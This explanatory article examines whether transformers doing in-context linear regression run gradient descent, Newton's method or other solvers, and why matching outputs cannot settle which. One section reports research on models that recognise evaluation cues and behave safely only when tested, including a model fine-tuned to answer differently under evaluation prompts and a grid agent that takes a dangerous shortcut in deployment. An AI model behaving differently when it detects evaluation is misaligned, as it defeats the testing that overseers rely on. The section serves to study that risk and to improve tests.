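# Telling apart the algorithms a neural network might run when their outputs agree

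## Background: learning a linear function from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to carry out a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the network's weights. Large language models made this ability well known. For example, given a few French words paired with their English translations, OpenAI's GPT-3 can translate the next French word. It is hard to study how a network does this with ordinary language, because nobody can write down the correct procedure for most language tasks. Researchers have therefore turned to a much simpler case, in which the examples are numbers.

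The prompt holds pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of numbers, and each y is a single number that depends on x through some hidden rule. The prompt ends with one more x, the query, and the network must predict its y. When the hidden rule is linear, a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) can learn to do this almost as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. We can't tell from accuracy alone how the network makes its predictions. It might reduce its error on the examples in small steps, as gradient descent does. It might build up a matrix inverse, average over possible rules weighted by their probability, or use a shortcut that works only on data like its training data. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, notes that researchers have found many ways a transformer could solve such problems,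 but that it is still unclear whether training produces them.

### The regression task

Most later work follows the setup of Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* For each prompt they draw a hidden weight vector w, a list of 20 numbers, from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The example inputs and the query come independently from the same distribution. Each label is the inner product of the two lists,

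y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀,

with no noise. The network receives the inputs and labels in alternation, then the query, and never w itself.

The network was a small GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and it was not trained on any text. At each training step, Garg and colleagues drew 64 new prompts, had the network predict each label from the pairs before it, and adjusted its parameters to reduce the squared error. Training used 32 million different weight vectors over 500,000 steps, and the tests used new ones.

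They report squared error divided by 20, so a predictor that always answers zero scores 1. With 20 examples, least squares has 20 equations for 20 unknowns, so it recovers w exactly and its error falls to 0. The network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. With fewer than 20 examples, no method can recover w. Ten examples, for instance, determine only the part of w that lies in the ten directions they span, so even the best predictor has an average error of 0.5. The network stayed close to least squares there too.

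The network must be working out its answer from the examples in the prompt, rather than storing weight vectors during training and looking up the nearest one. Garg and colleagues calculated that the best match among 32 million stored vectors would give an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times the network's error with 40 examples. A second network, trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, was almost as accurate as the first, although the best stored vector would then give an error of about 0.5. They also held the examples fixed and varied the query. The direction in which the prediction rose fastest lined up almost perfectly with w, or, when there were few examples, with the part of w that the examples reveal.

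Everything above applies to prompts like those in training. For a stricter check, they drew the prompts differently without changing the network. Least squares has an error of 0 in every row below.

| Change to the prompt | Network's error with 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All inputs lie in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.00057 |
| Example inputs share one pattern of signs, the query does not | 0.004 |
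| Hidden weights 3 times as large | 0.0278 |
| Hidden weights a third as large | 0.0012 |
| Inputs 3 times as large | 0.58 |
| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |

The row on sign patterns is evidence against a search for similar examples, since the query then has no close neighbors. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the network's error peaked near 20 examples, as the error of least squares is known to do. But the network made large errors on rescaled inputs. It also did badly when inputs varied far more in some directions than in others. It did about as well as least squares for the first 10 examples, and then its error stopped falling. Garg and colleagues concluded that the network had learned linear regression "to some generality", and left identifying its algorithm to future work.

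### The candidate solvers

Linear regression suits this question because, unlike translating French, it has a set of good solvers that are old and thoroughly understood. Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that because the natural methods are known, one can ask precisely which of them a trained transformer emulates.

We write X for the matrix whose rows are the n example inputs, y for the vector of their labels, and S for XᵀX, a square matrix that measures how the inputs vary together. A solver computes an estimate ŵ from X and y, then predicts ŵ·x for the query x.

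Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weight vector with the smallest squared error on the examples:

ŵ = S⁺Xᵀy.

Here S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever S has one. With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and the pseudo-inverse gives the shortest, or minimum-norm, one. This vector has no component at right angles to all the examples, so OLS predicts zero for a query in any such direction.

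Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on the squared length of the weight vector:

ŵ = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. A larger λ pulls the estimate harder toward zero, which helps when the labels are noisy. As λ shrinks to nothing, ridge turns into minimum-norm OLS.

Gradient descent (GD) approaches the answer in steps. It starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves against the slope of the average squared error on the examples:

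w′ = w − (η/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y).

The number η sets the step size. From w = 0 the first step gives w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the query x becomes

(η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

One gradient step thus weights each example's label by how well its input lines up with the query. With η = 1, this is the "averaging" baseline that Garg and colleagues tested. Their network beat it by a wide margin, so the network cannot be taking just one plain step of that size. Further steps correct the estimate and, if η is small enough, converge to minimum-norm OLS. The number of steps needed depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S, which measures how unevenly the inputs spread over directions. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites the standard result that GD needs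 a number of steps that grows like κ·log(1/ε) to bring the error down to ε.

Iterative Newton's method also works in steps, but it improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

M′ = 2M − MSM, with ŵ = MXᵀy.

Newton's method starts from a suitably small multiple of S. For example, to invert the single number s = 4, it can start from the guess m = 0.2, for which sm is 0.8 and misses 1 by 0.2. The update 2m − sm² gives 0.24, which reduces the error in sm to 0.04, and the next update gives 0.2496, which reduces it to 0.0016. Each update squares the error, while a GD step only multiplies the remaining error in each direction by a fixed factor. According to Fu and colleagues, the number of steps Newton's method needs grows like log κ + log log(1/ε), which is exponentially fewer than GD needs.

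The last candidate is the Bayes predictor, which averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors, weighting each by its probability given the examples. No other predictor has a lower expected squared error. Suppose that the coordinates of w are Gaussian with variance τ² and that the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². The probability of w given the examples then decreases as ‖Xw − y‖²/σ² + ‖w‖²/τ² grows, so the most probable w minimizes the squared error plus σ²/τ² times the squared length of w. Because a Gaussian peaks at its mean, this w is also the average weight vector. The Bayes predictor is therefore ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², as *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) points out. It becomes OLS as the noise vanishes.

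Of these five names, "OLS", "ridge" and "Bayes predictor" each specify an answer without specifying how to compute it, while GD and Newton's method are procedures for computing one. Much confusion in the debate comes from forgetting this difference. For example, you can compute the ridge answer by inverting a matrix, running GD on the penalized error, or updating the solution one example at a time, and a network that outputs the ridge answer might be doing any of these.

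### What a transformer layer computes

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the prompt and updates these vectors layer by layer. Garg and colleagues alternated inputs and labels across positions. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) instead puts each pair (x, y) in a single position, with a zero in place of the query's missing label, which simplifies the algebra. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vectors, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed. In the GPT-2 design, attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones.

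Attention works as follows. Learned matrices turn the vector hⱼ at each position j into a key kⱼ, a value vⱼ and a query vector qⱼ (no relation to the query at the end of the prompt). Position t then updates its own vector:

hₜ′ = hₜ + P Σⱼ aₜⱼvⱼ, with aₜⱼ = exp(kⱼ·qₜ) / Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·qₜ).

P is another learned matrix. The softmax in the second formula exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total of the results. The weights aₜⱼ are therefore positive and add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the values. A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, side by side and adds up their results.

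Linear attention removes the softmax and uses the raw score kⱼ·qₜ as the weight:

hₜ′ = hₜ + P Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·qₜ).

Weights can now be negative or large, and the layer returns a sum of products instead of an average. If the values carry the labels and the keys and query vectors carry the inputs, the sum has the form Σ yⱼ(xⱼ·x), the same as the first GD prediction above. Von Oswald and colleagues start their argument for gradient descent from this resemblance.

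*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) mentions that linear attention is widely used in efficient transformer designs. Theorists like it because a layer made only of sums and products is simple enough to analyze exactly, but such a layer cannot divide. Hagiwara observes that least squares requires division, which GD imitates through repeated multiplication and addition. A standard transformer can divide, both in the softmax and in layer normalization, which divides each vector by the spread of its entries. A theorem about linear attention may therefore fail to describe a standard transformer on the same task. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) partly addresses this by proving that a softmax layer comes to behave like a linear one as the prompt grows very long, including for in-context regression. It is less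 clear how much this result helps with prompts of 40 examples.

### What, how and where

This subject depends on a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew between three levels of explanation. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of his book on vision, he illustrates them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. It adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as starting with the last digit and carrying. The level of implementation covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr stressed that the levels constrain each other only loosely. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register, and a register that works in binary may give the same totals by different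 steps.

For the regression network, the computational level is the map from prompts to predictions. The algorithmic level is the sequence of intermediate results, such as successively better weight vectors or matrix inverses. The implementation level is the layers, heads and weights that produce those results. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models. It suggests studying the computation by comparison with ideal solutions, the algorithm through systematic errors, and the implementation by changing internal activations. Akyürek and colleagues use Marr's terms for the regression task. They treat the match between a transformer's predictions and those of a standard solver as a finding about the computational level, and examine the network's internal states to study the algorithmic level.

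According to Marr, it matters which algorithm produces good predictions because "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when conditions push them to their limits. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for perceiving depth with two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human vision persuaded them that the brain does not use the first and uses something close to the second.

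Rescaling the inputs can similarly distinguish OLS from GD in regression, even though the two may be indistinguishable on training data. If every input is tripled, OLS fits weights a third as large and predicts the same labels. For GD with a fixed step size, tripling the inputs makes the error surface nine times as steep, so a step size that worked in training can overshoot further with every step. With inputs a third as large, the same number of steps can stop far short of the solution. Garg and colleagues measured large errors on rescaled inputs, which show that their network does not compute OLS on every prompt, but a fixed step size is only one of several possible causes.

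## Why matching outputs do not fix the algorithm

A test such as rescaling the inputs can rule out an algorithm. But even if a network's outputs match an algorithm's on every test, the network may be running a different one. Testers can try only finitely many prompts, and many different functions agree on any finite set. Even the network's predictions for every possible prompt would reveal only which function it computes, and different algorithms can compute the same function.

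### Finitely many tests leave many functions open

Suppose a prompt holds two examples: x = (1, 0) with label 2, and x = (1, 1) with label 3. Only the weight vector (2, 1) fits both, so OLS returns it. Now take one GD step from w = 0 instead. Write β for η/n, so that a step is

w′ = w − β(Sw − Xᵀy),

and set β = 0.5. The step gives (2.5, 1.5). For the query (1, −1), OLS and the GD step both predict 1. For the query (1, 1), OLS predicts 3 and the GD step predicts 4.

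The two weight vectors agree on the query (1, −1) only because their difference, (0.5, 0.5), is at right angles to it. In 20 dimensions, any two different weight vectors agree on a 19-dimensional space of queries. Agreement on one query is also a poor guide to how close two solvers are. A second GD step gives weights of (1.75, 1.0), which are closer to the OLS weights, but the prediction for (1, −1) becomes 0.75 and no longer matches the OLS prediction.

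If a solver always predicts by multiplying the query by some weight vector, its answers to 20 queries in independent directions determine that vector for one set of examples. But a tester can't assume that a network works this way, and would have to repeat the queries for every new set of examples. In the task that Garg and colleagues used, a prompt with 40 examples and a query contains 860 numbers. At 16 bits per number, there are 2¹³⁷⁶⁰ possible prompts. A network could match OLS on every prompt that anyone tries and differ from it on others, as theirs did when they tripled the inputs.

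If a network passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from some distribution, its failure rate on that distribution is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds whatever algorithm the network runs, but it doesn't limit the failure rate on prompts drawn in another way.

### Newton's method can equal gradient descent on every prompt

Even knowing a network's output on every possible prompt would not determine which algorithm it runs. Regression provides a proof. If Newton's method starts from M = βI and GD starts from w = 0 with step size β, then k Newton iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ GD steps, whatever the examples are.

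To prove this, take one eigenvector of S at a time. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the matrix S simply multiplies by s. Let b be the component of Xᵀy in that direction. If s is positive, the OLS weight there is b/s, and a GD step changes the distance from it as follows:

b/s − w′ = (1 − βs)(b/s − w).

Each step thus multiplies the remaining error by 1 − βs. After t steps from zero, the weight is

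w = [1 − (1 − βs)ᵗ] b/s.

In Newton's method, M starts as a multiple of the identity, and each later M is a combination of powers of S. Along the same eigenvector, M is therefore also just a number, m, and the update is m′ = 2m − sm². Hence

1 − sm′ = (1 − sm)².

Since m starts at β, the remaining error factor starts at 1 − βs, and each iteration squares it. After k iterations it is (1 − βs) raised to the power 2ᵏ, the same factor that 2ᵏ GD steps leave. If s = 0, no example input has any component in that direction, so b = 0 and both methods leave the weight at zero. The two weight vectors therefore agree along every eigenvector, so they are equal. The proof does not require the methods to converge, so the weights still match when β is too large and both methods diverge.

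For the two examples above, S has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Xᵀy is (5, 3). Newton's first iteration from M = 0.5I gives

M′ = 2(0.5I) − (0.5I)S(0.5I) = I − 0.25S,

with rows (0.5, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75). Multiplying by (5, 3) gives (1.75, 1.0), the same as two GD steps.

| GD steps | Newton iterations | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (2.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | 1 | (1.75, 1.0) |
| 3 | no counterpart | (2.0, 1.125) |
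| 4 | 2 | (1.9375, 1.0625) |

GD and Newton's method are different algorithms by any ordinary standard, even though in exact arithmetic their outputs match on every prompt. GD computes the weights (2.0, 1.125) on its way to the fourth step, whereas Newton's method skips them and computes an approximate inverse matrix instead. Ten Newton iterations reach the same result as 1,024 GD steps, much as four squarings give 3¹⁶, which otherwise takes 15 multiplications by 3.

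The identity depends on the starting point. Fu and colleagues, who argue that trained transformers resemble Newton's method more than gradient descent, start from a multiple of S, M = αS. The same algebra then shows that k iterations equal 2ᵏ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies each step by the matrix αS. They also mention a finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method. So the claims that a network runs gradient descent and that it runs Newton's method conflict only if they also describe the steps in between.

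### Coincidences between solvers

Solvers that compute different functions can also produce the same outputs, either after many steps or on certain data. GD from zero converges to minimum-norm OLS whenever β is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of S, so a tester who sees OLS predictions can't rule out GD run for many steps.

With Gaussian weights and noise, ridge regression is also the Bayes predictor. In cases like this, we can't tell from accurate predictions whether a network averages over many weight vectors or solves a single penalized least-squares problem.

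One GD step can even give the same answer as OLS. If the input (1, 0) in the example is replaced by (1, −1), with label 1, the two inputs are orthogonal and equally long, and S is 2I. One GD step with β = 0.5 then gives (2, 1), exactly the OLS answer. In general, if the inputs are orthogonal and each has squared length s, one step with β = 1/s removes all the error and one step with β = 1/(s + λ) gives the ridge answer, so the candidates differ only in step size on such prompts.

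Long prompts with Gaussian inputs come close to this. With 2,000 examples in 20 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of S is typically about 1.5 times the smallest, and each GD step with the best fixed β removes at least 80% of the remaining error in every direction. With 40 examples, the ratio is in the tens, and a step may remove only a few percent of the error in the slowest direction. Short prompts and uneven inputs are therefore much better for telling solvers apart.

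### The argument before neural networks

Edward Moore proved an early version of the finite-test argument in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it to a new state, and each state produces an output. Moore's experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but can't open the machine. Moore proved that after any such experiment, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. For example, an experiment with 1,000 inputs can't distinguish a machine that always prints 0 from one that prints 0 for the first 1,000 inputs and then switches to 1.

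Knowing the maximum number of states helps in telling machines apart by their outputs. If two machines with at most n states each ever respond differently, some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs shows the difference. Without such a limit, no algorithm can decipher every machine, although one can decipher a large part of them, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*.

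Other pairs of machines always give the same outputs. For example, a lamp that a button turns on and off can be run by a machine with two states, or by one with four states that counts presses up to four, starts again, and lights the lamp on odd counts. Pressing the button and watching the lamp cannot reveal which machine is inside.

Psychologists met this problem when they debated whether people imagine objects in a picture-like format or as abstract propositions. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behavioral evidence can test a representation only together with the processes that act on it, because a change in the processes can compensate for a change in the representation.

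His proof is short. Let E encode a stimulus as an internal state, T transform that state, and D turn the result into a response. Suppose that f translates each state of this model into a different state of a rival format, and that f⁻¹ translates back. Build the rival model from

E* = fE, T* = fTf⁻¹, D* = Df⁻¹.

When the rival runs, each f cancels the next f⁻¹, leaving DTE, the original response. The rival's steps also match the original's, so it can reproduce reaction times if it can translate and transform fast enough. Anderson granted that knowledge of how the brain implements these steps might rule this out.

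A rival model can match the original's outputs without translating back and forth between representations. In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture model, they rotate a grid of filled and empty squares in small steps until the letter is upright, then compare it with a stored grid. In the propositional model, they hold a list of lines, lengths and angles, and change the letter's angle in equally small steps. Both models take longer for letters that are tilted further.

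A solver can match GD step for step without ever forming a weight vector. It instead stores the residuals, the parts of the labels that it has not yet explained. In the two-example prompt, the residuals start at (2, 3), become (−0.5, −1) after the first GD step, and become (0.25, 0.25) after the second. For the query (1, 1), the running prediction goes from 0 to 4 to 2.75. GD makes the same predictions using the weights (2.5, 1.5) after the first step and (1.75, 1.0) after the second.

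Anderson considered the difference between such models almost meaningless when they match step by step. By that standard, gradient descent on weights and gradient descent on residuals are the same algorithm written in different notation. Newton's method is a different algorithm, because it reaches the answer in k steps where gradient descent needs 2ᵏ. Models can still be refuted under Anderson's result, but evidence against one counts equally against all its equivalents. He thought that finding any model that fits all the data would be more useful than settling the dispute between pictures and propositions.

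### Timing, errors and resources as evidence

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought this conclusion was premature. In *Rules and Representations* (1988), he calls two theories weakly equivalent if they specify different mechanisms with the same input-output behavior. Strong equivalence also requires the same internal states and the same rules for moving between them. In his view, a claim about an algorithm's steps can be true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it.

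He also argued that scientists can test such claims. Suppose two theories predict a person's reaction times equally well, but one uses an equation added for the purpose, while the other derives them from the number of operations. Psychologists would prefer the second, because it treats time as a sign of how much computing was done. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, lists three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence: relative complexity, errors and intermediate states. Another critique of Anderson, *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argues that his theorem does not support his conclusions.

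Reaction times can also fit more than one algorithm. In Saul Sternberg's memory-scanning experiments, people decided whether an item was on a list they had just memorized, and their reaction times rose in a straight line with the length of the list. Searching the list one item at a time would produce this result, but so would checking all the items at once if each check slowed down as the list grew. *Cognitive Architectures*, a later chapter of Dawson's book, uses these experiments to show how psychologists can infer different processes from the same results.

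In a transformer, depth is the closest analogue of reaction time. Every prompt passes through the same number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps the network can take. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of S is 100 times the smallest. With the best fixed step size, each GD step leaves about 98% of the error in the slowest direction, so 12 steps leave 79%. Twelve Newton iterations from a matching start reduce the error as much as 4,096 GD steps, leaving almost none. If a 12-layer network solves such prompts accurately, it can't be taking one plain GD step per layer. Fu and colleagues use this kind of evidence to argue for Newton's method.

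This inference requires knowing what one layer can do. Pylyshyn separates a system's rules and representations from its functional architecture, the operations built into it. Researchers know a transformer's built-in operations exactly, unlike the brain's. But a layer with many attention heads and a feed-forward network might perform several gradient descent steps in one pass, or rescale the steps so that fewer are needed. Comparing networks of different depths helps if they have learned the same algorithm.

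Width limits how much a network can store at each position, but a narrow network can still run Newton's method by spreading the matrix it uses over the positions in the prompt. In 20 dimensions, that matrix has 400 numbers, while GD can work with 20 weights. Fu and colleagues prove that vectors whose length grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions are enough for Newton's method.

Procedures that are equal in exact arithmetic can still give different answers on a computer because of rounding. GD and Newton's method round different intermediate numbers, so their answers can differ in the last digits, especially when S is close to having no inverse. For a trained network, these differences are probably too small to help tell the algorithms apart. With 40 examples, the network that Garg and colleagues trained typically missed the label by about 0.1, which is thousands of times larger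 than ordinary rounding errors.

Failures are easier to observe, and they are good evidence against many candidates. For example, they can show that a network does not compute OLS everywhere. But failures are still outputs, so they can't separate GD from Newton's method with the matching start, because these two also fail identically. Telling them apart requires knowing something about the computation between input and output.

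*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that, in psychology, processing times and similar evidence can't favor one computational model over another unless the model's kinds of state correspond to kinds of brain state. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a similar requirement for explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. To be explanatorily faithful, its intermediate results must also closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, on a stated distribution of inputs.

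Their definition would separate GD from Newton's method. Read literally, it would also separate GD on weights from GD on residuals, so anyone who uses it must decide which changes of notation to ignore. Some changes surely don't matter. For example, rotating all the key and query vectors in an attention head in the same way leaves every score kⱼ·qₜ the same. The network's internals change but its behavior doesn't, and this hardly counts as a new algorithm.

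### Safety tests that a model can recognize

The finite-test argument matters in practice when developers test whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended goals and rules wherever people use it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems that can pick up cues that they are being evaluated, such as a standard opening instruction or a familiar question format. The system need not understand what a cue means, as long as its behavior depends on it.

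His theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behavior in only finitely many interactions, that the possible systems include some whose behavior depends on the cues, and that two of these systems behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Both systems then give every possible set of test results with the same probability, so no rule for interpreting the results can do better than guessing which system produced them.

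The proof is short because the third assumption is that the pair of systems exists. The theorem doesn't show that any particular trained model has such a counterpart, and Santos-Grueiro says it is not a universal impossibility result. To show that such systems can exist, he fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer with one label under an evaluation instruction and another under a deployment instruction.

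Santos-Grueiro also simulated a simpler case, in which an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid and must avoid lava. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge in the evaluation layouts, but only half the time in the deployment layouts, where the lava is just as dangerous. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes the safe path only when it detects enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. He ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting.

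| Agent | Failures in evaluation | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Unlike GD and Newton's method with the matching start, these two agents compute different functions, so better tests can separate them. Santos-Grueiro proves that how much an agent's observations reveal about whether it is in evaluation or deployment limits how much its behavior can differ between the two. If they reveal nothing, its behavior must be the same in both. Evaluators can therefore improve a test by removing these cues, without looking inside the system. In the grid example, 100,000 runs with guardrails did not expose the shortcut, but ten runs on deployment layouts would have had a 99.9% chance of producing at least one failure.

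## The case that the network runs gradient descent

With the right weights, a single linear attention layer makes exactly the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this, then trained such a layer on regression and compared its weights with those in their proof. Their evidence is therefore about the computation itself as well as its outputs. It is very strong for one linear layer, but it weakens as the network gets closer to a standard transformer.

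### One layer as one step

Each example occupies one position, with the vector (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query's position starts as (x, 0). The layer has to compute β Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which is the prediction after one GD step from w = 0, with β again standing for η/n. To get this sum, let the keys and query vectors copy the inputs and drop the labels. Let the values copy the labels with a minus sign and drop the inputs, and let P multiply everything by β:

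kᵢ = (xᵢ, 0), q = (x, 0), vᵢ = (0, −yᵢ), P = βI.

The attention sum runs over the examples only, so the query's vector becomes

(x, 0) + β Σ (0, −yᵢ)(xᵢ·x) = (x, −β Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)).

The last entry is the GD prediction with its sign reversed, and the network's final read-out reverses it back.

The minus sign is there because the layer updates the examples too. The label stored at position j becomes

yⱼ′ = yⱼ − β Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ) = yⱼ − w₁·xⱼ,

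where w₁ is the weight vector after one GD step. This is the residual that w₁ leaves. A second layer with the same weights works on these residuals and so takes the second GD step. The network thus runs the version of GD that stores residuals, and it never forms a weight vector.

In each layer, the weight matrices W_K, W_Q and W_V produce the keys, queries and values. Together with a fourth matrix, P, they affect the output only through the products W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V. For a gradient descent step, W_KᵀW_Q must have ones on the diagonal for the input entries and zeros everywhere else, and PW_V must be zero except for −β in the corner entry for the label. Doubling the first product and halving the second changes no output, so the construction fixes the weights only up to such a rescaling.

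### Comparing a trained layer with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues used prompts with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. They drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and the hidden weights from a Gaussian, added no noise, and trained one linear attention layer to predict the query's label. They compared this layer with one step of gradient descent from zero, using the step size that gave the lowest error over 10,000 tasks.

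The weakest part of their evidence is that the predictions agree. On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer and the GD step had the same error and made almost identical predictions. The researchers also measured how each prediction changes with the query, which for a linear predictor reveals its weight vector. The two vectors had nearly the same direction and length. They don't match merely because both methods solve the task well, since one GD step with the best step size removes only about half of the squared error on such prompts, whereas OLS would remove all of it. But a single linear layer can't divide, so OLS was never a realistic alternative.

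The trained layer also fails in the same way as the gradient descent step, which is better evidence than their agreement when both succeed. When the researchers enlarged the inputs, the step became too long and its error rose steeply, and the layer's error rose in the same way. The two also matched when the researchers rescaled the hidden weights, or drew the inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, none of which had been used in training.

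The researchers then applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained only for a single application. With full-size updates, both the layer and the gradient descent step soon diverged. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, both lowered the error steadily for 50 steps. There is no particular reason to expect this from a layer that had merely learned a good formula for a single step.

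The strongest evidence comes from the weights. The researchers divided W_KᵀW_Q by the average of its diagonal and multiplied PW_V by the same number, to remove the arbitrary scaling between them. The trained products then matched the construction closely by eye. With 10-dimensional inputs, the two products have 242 entries. Half of these can't affect the prediction of a single layer, so the evidence is the match in the other 121, which could have taken many other values. Averaging the trained and constructed weights also gave a network with the same error as both. This adds little for one layer, since the average of two nearly equal matrices is nearly equal to each of them, but it is a useful check in deeper networks.

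Comparing weights reveals more than comparing behavior because a linear attention layer is an explicit formula. The two products of its weight matrices determine its output on every possible prompt, including untested ones, so being able to test only finitely many prompts is largely no longer a problem. They also determine which numbers the layer multiplies and adds to compute that output.

The formula β Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) can be described as a step of gradient descent or as a kernel smoother, a method that predicts by adding up the known labels, each weighted by the similarity of its input to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent for one layer, but argue that the kernel smoother description seems adequate only in that case, because deeper networks keep correcting the labels and so lower the error step by step. Much of the case for calling the computation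 gradient descent therefore depends on deeper networks.

### Deeper networks and GD++

The construction extends directly to more layers, with one GD step in each. But a trained network that used one linear layer twice had a lower error than two steps of plain GD, even when GD used the best step sizes. As training went on, the network's predictions moved away from those of plain GD and toward those of a variant called GD++.

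In GD++, each layer also changes the inputs, replacing every x by (I − γS)x for some number γ. The construction needs only one change: the values now carry the inputs as well as the labels. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, a plain GD step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − βs. After one GD++ layer, the inputs have shrunk by the factor 1 − γs in that direction, so the next layer multiplies the error by

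1 − βs(1 − γs)².

The large eigenvalues shrink most, so a single step size suits all directions better. For example, on prompts with 25 examples, the trained networks used a γ of about 0.099, and the researchers found eigenvalues from 0.097 to 7.7 across 10,000 tasks. The transformation maps this range to values between about 0.095 and 1.5, which cuts the ratio of largest to smallest from about 80 to 16. Each further layer adds higher powers of s, and Fu and colleagues later interpreted the resulting speed as a sign of Newton's method.

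The match with GD++ was close, but it needed more help as the networks grew.

| Trained network | Reference | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | One GD step | Almost perfectly, and averaged weights work |
| One linear layer used twice | Two GD++ steps | Almost perfectly, and averaged weights work |
| Five different linear layers | Five GD++ steps with 10 extra fitted numbers | Almost perfectly in predictions, but averaging the weights raises the error |
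| One softmax layer with one head | One GD step | Poorly, and the network has a higher error |
| One softmax layer with two heads | One GD step | Much better, but less well than a linear layer |

Averaging failed at five layers because a rescaling in one layer can affect the next, so aligning two sets of weights takes more than one correction per layer. The researchers left the search for a better correction to later work. Averaging can fail this way even if both networks run the same algorithm, so the failure isn't evidence against GD++, but it leaves the evidence for the five-layer network mostly behavioral. The match between GD++ and these deeper networks also got worse far from the training data. For networks with more than two layers, the researchers kept all values between −10 and 10 after every step in both the network and the reference algorithm, so some of the remaining agreement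 on very large inputs may come from this shared limit.

Standard transformers also use layer normalization, which made both the error and the match to GD worse. All the experiments so far put an example's input and label in the same position, whereas Garg and colleagues alternated them. With alternating positions, a two-layer network reached the error of one GD step rather than two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before the network's error fell, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next position. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that the first layer copies each label next to its input and the second takes the GD step. They could train this network only when the first layer used softmax.

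They also tried a nonlinear task, fitting sine waves from 10 points. A feed-forward network transformed each point, then passed the results to one linear attention layer. The trained network made nearly the same predictions as one whose attention layer they had fixed to take a GD step on the transformed points.

### When a fitted reference stops being a test

Plain gradient descent failed to match the deeper networks, so the researchers replaced it with an algorithm that has more adjustable numbers. This can be legitimate, but a good fit is then weaker evidence that the network runs that algorithm, because extra adjustable numbers make a good fit easier to get.

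GD++ has two numbers per layer, a step size and γ. Suppose a linear attention layer treats all input directions alike, does not mix inputs with labels, and does not use labels to compute attention scores. Then its W_KᵀW_Q is a multiple of the identity on the inputs, and its PW_V has one number for inputs and one for labels. Removing the free rescaling leaves two numbers, the same two as in GD++. GD++ therefore describes every layer of this kind, whatever the layer is for. The good fit is still informative, because the five-layer network has 1,210 entries in its products and could have been far less regular. It shows that training produced simple, symmetric layers, but not that they run gradient descent rather than something else such layers can do.

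One step of preconditioned gradient descent from w = 0 gives ŵ = AXᵀy for some matrix A. If A may change from prompt to prompt, all the candidate solvers count as one such step: A = S⁺ gives OLS, A = (S + λI)⁻¹ gives ridge regression, and A = M, the estimate in Newton's method, gives that method's solution. Describing the network as running preconditioned gradient descent therefore distinguishes between these solvers only if A is the same for every prompt, or if the description includes how the network computes A.

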